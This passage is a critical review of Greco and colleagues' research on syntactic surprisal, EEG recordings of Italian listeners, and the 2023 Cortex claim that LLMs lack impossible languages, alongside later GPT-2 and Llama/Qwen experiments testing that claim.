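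The sentences also test hierarchical structure only weakly. In the strongly predictable ones, the word that settles the reading comes right before *la*. In the weakly predictable one, "ieri" comes two words before *porta*. None of the examples separates related words by the long distances that Chomsky used to argue against string models. The results therefore support the use of word classes much better than they support hierarchical structure.

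At the start of the paper, Greco and his co-authors say they want to show which kind of surprisal correlates well with behaviour or brain activity, but they measured neither. They took the right answers in the table from the grammar of Italian. This is reasonable for sentences as clear as these, but it means they compare four calculations with what a listener ought to do.

They also left out neural language models, including LLMs. Several groups had already used surprisal values from such models to predict brain activity during listening, with some success. An LLM appears to predict words from a string of words alone, and Greco and his co-authors acknowledge that, if so, its success would count against their argument. They reply that researchers have found grammatical categories and hierarchical structure inside some of these models. Frank, one of the five authors, had co-written one of the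 studies they cite, on a model called BERT. But nobody could say what part this structure played in the models' predictions, so Greco and his co-authors left the models out.

This answer preserves the claim that good predictions need syntax but makes it harder to test, because a model with no built-in grammar can be said to lack syntax if it predicts badly and to have learned some if it predicts well. Accepting the answer also means accepting that a system can acquire hierarchical structure by training on text, which concedes much more than the paper's title suggests.

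### From calculations to brain recordings

A year later, in *Brain and grammar*, Cometa, Battaglini and colleagues (2024) played sentences of the same design to 32 Italian speakers and recorded their brain activity from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). Each participant heard each of 150 sentences four times. After each round, they answered two questions about what they had heard, and they got half of them right. Cometa and colleagues say the questions were only meant to encourage attention, but that score is weak evidence that people were following the sentences.

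Greco is the fourth of eleven authors. He did the lexical analysis and wrote the first draft with Cometa and Chiara Battaglini, who ran the experiment. Moro contributed the theoretical syntax, and Frank the computational linguistics.

The clearest finding is that when the start of the sentence showed which reading was meant, brain responses to "the door" and "brings her" differed while people were hearing the phrase. When it did not, the responses differed only after the phrase, once the next words had made the reading clear. This is what one would expect if listeners work out the structure as soon as possible. The later difference is harder to interpret, though, because the next words also differ ("è aperta" in one sentence, "a casa" in the other).

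To compare the four kinds of surprisal, the team measured how much brain responses differed between each pair of the five sentence types. They then checked whether the pairs that differed more in brain response also differed more in surprisal.

| Kind of surprisal | Correlation with brain differences during the phrase |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | −0.17 |
| N-gram | −0.15 |
| Lexical | Not significant |
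| Word-class | Not significant |

Cometa and colleagues read this as support for the 2023 paper, because syntactic surprisal has a correlate in the brain and word-class surprisal does not. But the simple n-gram model, which had done badly in 2023, did almost as well as the syntactic one. They reply that the two effects appeared at only partly overlapping electrodes and may reflect different aspects of processing.

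A bigger problem is that the correlations were negative. When a model gave two types of sentence very different surprisal values, the brain responses to them tended to be more alike. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis, and the authors say the reason needs further investigation. Each correlation is also based on only ten pairs of sentence types.

The team then used regression, which estimates the effect of several factors at once, and the outcome depended on which factors they included. With syntactic surprisal, lexical surprisal, phrase type and predictability in the model, only lexical surprisal had a significant effect. They then removed syntactic surprisal because it overlaps heavily with the combination of phrase type and predictability, and both phrase type and that combination became significant. When they added n-gram and word-class surprisal, these two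 had effects early in the sentence, and phrase type no longer had an effect. Cometa and colleagues think the last model was too complex for the amount of data. Still, its result does not fit well with their conclusion that surprisal based on word classes alone plays no significant role.

So the experiment gives fair evidence that the brain treats "the door" and "brings her" differently even when they sound the same, as Artoni and colleagues had found with implanted electrodes. It gives much weaker evidence that syntactic surprisal is the best measure of that difference.

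The models in the comparison were also weak by the standards of 2024. Cometa and colleagues estimated the models' probabilities from 10 million words of Italian web text, a tiny fraction of what an LLM is trained on. They mention the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but exclude them for the same reason as in 2023, that nobody can tell how structure inside them affects their predictions. But calculating an LLM's surprisal at *la* requires only the probability it assigns to that word, so the team could have compared the surprisal with the brain recordings without knowing how the model arrived at that probability.

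## The 2023 Cortex paper on language models and the tests of its claim

*Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* appeared online in *Cortex* on 17 July 2023 and in print in October. It is a four-page viewpoint by Moro, Greco and Cappa, in that order. By then Greco had belonged to Moro's research centre for ten years, and their paper on the four kinds of surprisal had come out in April. Greco organised a conference in Pavia, "Syntax meets the brain", on 13 and 14 July, but it can't have prompted the viewpoint, which the journal must have accepted before then.

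Stefano Cappa, a neurologist, had worked with Moro for more than twenty years. In 2001 they published a brain-imaging study that used sentences of invented words to separate the brain's response to syntax from its response to meaning. Cappa also co-authored "Negation in the brain", the paper whose title Greco's master's thesis echoes. At an IUSS Pavia open day in January 2023, *Linguistics at IUSS* (2023), Moro presented theoretical syntax, Cappa presented the neurobiology of language, and Greco spoke in the afternoon with the junior researchers.

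It is unclear who proposed the viewpoint or who wrote which part. The central idea was probably Moro's, since his single-author paper *Embodied syntax* (Moro, 2023) uses impossible languages in the same way to distinguish machines from brains. A copy on LingBuzz, an online archive for linguistics, lists only Moro and Greco (2024) as authors.

### The argument

Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) claim that LLMs have no equivalent of the languages that are impossible for humans. They conclude that LLMs are unsuitable models of the human language faculty, especially from a neurobiological point of view. Their argument starts from two premises, one about the difference between machines and humans and the other about the difference between competence and performance.

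Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the rule it follows. The distinction presumably matters here because an LLM that matches human performance by writing like a person doesn't necessarily have anything like human competence.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, the main critics of the claim, quote the viewpoint's statement that the distinction between possible and impossible languages "cannot be formulated by definition for LLM". They also report that the viewpoint describes possible languages as having hierarchical rules and impossible ones as having rules based on the linear order of words.

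Taken literally, "by definition" is too strong. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) side with Moro in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, but they cite a mathematical result that a learning method that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. Some languages must therefore be harder than others for any LLM to learn. Only experiments can settle whether those are the languages that humans cannot acquire.

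### The first test on a modern architecture

In *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, the linguist Stela Manova objects that there was no experiment. She asks which LLM produced an impossible language, what text it was trained on and which tokens (the pieces of words that an LLM works with) it used. Her questions concern both the *Cortex* paper and a 2024 letter to *Nature* by Moro and three other authors. The sentence she disputes, that LLMs can produce impossible languages, is from the letter, which Greco did not sign. But her objection also applies to the *Cortex* paper, because neither names such a model.

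Training an LLM to generate something useless turned out to be cheap, though Manova had thought that nobody would spend millions of dollars on it. In 2020 Mitchell and Bowers had already trained small recurrent networks, an older type of neural network, on three altered versions of English. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), these networks were nearly as accurate on a grammar test as one trained on normal English. By January 2024 Kallini and colleagues had done a larger study with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the transformer architecture that current LLMs also use.

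They altered a collection of about 100 million words of English in a dozen ways and trained new models on each version. The table shows how the main alterations change the sentence "She reads long books in the old library".

| Altered language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | old she the books library in reads long |
| Consistent shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | books library she in the long old reads |
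| Even-odd | Every other word first, then the rest | she long in old reads books the library |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards | library old the in books long reads she |
| Partial reversal | Backwards after a marker R at a random point | she reads long R library old the in books |
| Counting | The verb ending becomes a marker S, four words after the verb | she read long books in the S old library |

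To compare the models, Kallini and colleagues used perplexity, which is calculated from surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

A model with an average surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

Normal English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the consistent shuffles. The reversed languages were much closer to English in perplexity, and the counting language barely differed from a control version with the marker right after the verb ("she read S long books").

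An average over all words is a poor measure of how well a model learned the counting rule, though, because few of the words are markers. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker, where the control model did clearly better. The other models also learned to expect the marker four words after the verb, but less well. The team explains this by information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. Text with this property suits a model that predicts one word at a time.

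This is good evidence against the claim that LLMs learn all languages equally easily, at least for GPT-2 small. It is weaker evidence about hierarchical structure because, as Hunter (2024) points out in the title of his reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. A constituent is a group of words that forms a phrase. The marker comes right after the verb in one language and four words later in the other, so the experiment compares a short distance with a longer one, and counting is enough to find both positions.

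Testing the *Cortex* paper's argument instead requires comparing a counting rule with a rule that depends on phrases. The phrase-based rule could, for example, put the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. Hunter suspects that a more natural language of this kind would be harder for models to learn than the counting language, because the distance between the verb and the marker varies. If he is right, GPT-2's preference for English comes from short distances and has little to do with the limits that Moro and Greco have in mind.

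### More languages, conflicting results

In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, which came to about 10 million words in English, and compared each language with shuffled and reversed versions of itself. In 11 of the 12, the real language had lower perplexity than all its altered versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping every two neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

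Comparisons across languages gave a different result. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled within groups of three tokens. A program using perplexity to separate real from impossible languages reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. The test is demanding because real languages can differ in how predictable their texts are for reasons unrelated to what humans can learn.

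A third experiment by Yang and colleagues is more relevant to syntax. They reordered the words inside noun phrases, for example turning "the three fantastically interesting books" into "fantastically interesting three books the", an order that no known language uses as its normal one. As long as the phrase stayed together, perplexity did not distinguish orders that exist from those that don't. This suggests that GPT-2's biases are less restrictive than whatever has shaped human languages, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 learned something humans can't, since a language nobody speaks may still be learnable.

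Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a result much closer to what the *Cortex* paper would predict. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, with 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each, and on six altered versions of every language. The real language was easier for the model on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892), and in most cases the two learning curves were nearly the same.

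Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal and swapping the first and third tokens of each sentence each made only two harder. The first-and-third swap is a useful test because it ignores phrases completely, but it leaves most of a long sentence intact and may be too small a change to matter.

Full reversal is a poor example of an impossible language for this purpose. A backwards sentence keeps the same words in the same phrases, so even a learner that relied entirely on hierarchical structure might find it no harder to learn. Ziv and colleagues reply that reversal breaks other universal principles, such as the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. Without the reversed languages, 26 of 45 comparisons go in the expected direction, which is still not clearly better than chance.

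The reason the two groups disagree is uncertain. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, and they concede that these choices could have changed the results. They add that a real preference for human languages should not disappear when the settings change. That is a fair point, and their own finding of no preference should also hold up under different settings.

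### Larger models

All these experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They reused the altered languages from Kallini's group. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching normal English.

| Altered language | GPT-2 (117 million) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
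|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Consistent shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Counting words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages as long as the alteration follows a rule that preserves meaning. They say their results are closer to the position of Chomsky and other theorists than to earlier findings with small models. The results for reversal and counting support their conclusion, but the 17% gap for consistent shuffles is harder to describe as mastery.

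Size may not be the main reason for the change. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them, or continued their training, on altered English. Within the Qwen family, the gap for consistent shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. The largest drops in the table are between GPT-2 and models with far more previous training. The GPT-2 figure for counting is odd, because Kallini and colleagues had found almost no difference in perplexity there. The 1.2% for the largest model is an average over all words, so it could hide a larger difference at the markers.

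A model that learns scrambled English after English is closer to the adults in the scanner studies, who already had a first language, than to a child learning one. The study therefore supports the view that LLMs can learn impossible rules, but it doesn't show that a large model with no previous training would learn an impossible language as easily as English.

### Judging sentences and writing them

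Perplexity is an indirect measure of grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues question whether researchers can infer grammaticality from sentence probabilities at all. An improbable sentence can be grammatical, as Chomsky meant to show with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

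In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) tested two abilities separately in GPT-2-style models trained on altered English. The models' ability to tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one declined only gradually, depending on how far the alteration had moved related words apart. They were much worse at writing new sentences than models trained on normal English, and produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths.

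The first result favours the *Cortex* paper, since the models kept much of their sensitivity to grammar in languages that supposedly no human community could use. The second result counts against it. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages may be missing from the world because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on. If so, a language that a model can judge but not write would be roughly an impossible language for that model, and Moro, Greco and Cappa say LLMs have no impossible languages. The second result also counts against the *Nature* letter's claim that LLMs produce impossible languages just as well as natural ones.

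### What a model has to share with humans

The sharpest exchange took place in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, argued in an article there that LLMs are useful to linguistics, and other researchers sent commentaries. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues cite the *Cortex* paper and restate its claim more strongly, calling LLMs "useless for linguistics". Greco is not among the four authors.

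They argue that the random shuffle has no structure and so is neither a possible language nor an impossible one. They say the altered languages that do have structure made little or no difference. Bowers and Mitchell make the same objection and add that a consistent shuffle is many languages, one for each sentence length, which would be hard for any learner. In their view, success with even some impossible languages is enough to refute LLMs as models of human learning.

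Bowers and Mitchell had written that only two of the altered versions in the 2024 study were harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, correctly reply that all of them were. But the difference in perplexity was small for reversal and counting, and the critics are right that the large differences came from the least language-like cases.

Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that LLMs are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still learn to represent hierarchy, just as children learn syntax from a stream of sound. They cite two studies of networks that learned to turn statements into questions. The networks in the earlier study learned a rule based on word order, but those in the later study, which used the same data and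 a more realistic training task, learned the hierarchical rule. This is a strong answer to any claim that LLMs lack hierarchical structure by definition, though it doesn't show that they can't also learn rules based on word order.

The two sides use different standards. If a model of the language faculty must have the same limits as humans, easily learning a single impossible language disqualifies it. Futrell and Mahowald think a model can be informative without sharing all human limits, because its successes and failures show which tendencies help a learner. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction*, want to use LLMs in this way. They propose, for example, reducing a model's near-perfect memory for long stretches of text to see whether it then has more trouble with impossible languages. They cite Moro's work and the *Cortex* paper for relatively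 clear examples of such languages. The *Cortex* paper's description of the models as "unsuitable" fits the stricter standard, and the evidence now leans toward its claim by that standard.

### The missing half of the comparison

The strict standard also requires humans to fail where LLMs succeed. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in the 2003 scanner study by Musso, Moro and colleagues, people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If the study is taken as a test of what people can learn, its result would therefore match what Jia's group found for large models on the counting rule.

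Defenders of the *Cortex* paper can reply that adults may solve an impossible rule as a puzzle, while a child acquiring a first language could not. As Manova and others have noted, this can't be tested, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. A stronger reply is that the scanner studies examined how the brain handled the rules, and Broca's area responded differently to possible and impossible ones. This is presumably why Moro, Greco and Cappa stress the neurobiological point of view.

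On that reading, the test should compare how an LLM handles the two types of rule internally, rather than its perplexity on them. Kallini and colleagues have some evidence on this. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced parts of its internal activity with the activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked when this changed the marker it predicted. Information about the subject moved through the network in much the same way in the control model and both counting models, though the control model developed this pattern sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. A separate test of how well the models represented phrases also found minimal differences.

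This part of the 2024 study supports the neurobiological version of the *Cortex* paper's claim, although the study is known as the main evidence against the paper. The support is limited because each model learned only one language, whereas each person in the scanner learned both types of rule. A closer comparison would be to teach one trained model a possible and an impossible rule and see whether it uses different parts of its network for each.

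### Greco on AI since 2023

Greco has added little to this debate. The 2024 paper on brain recordings mentions LLMs only to explain why the team left them out. In June 2026 his staff page at IUSS Pavia listed ten recent papers, mostly on negation, copular sentences and dative pronouns, and none of the titles mentions language models. Moro wrote both the *Nature* letter and the 2025 commentary with co-authors other than Greco, so their harsher wording does not show what Greco thinks now.

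Greco does not appear to have published or said anything about AI risk or governance. The *Cortex* paper is about whether LLMs can serve as models of the human mind, and its conclusion is compatible with any opinion on how capable or dangerous these systems are.
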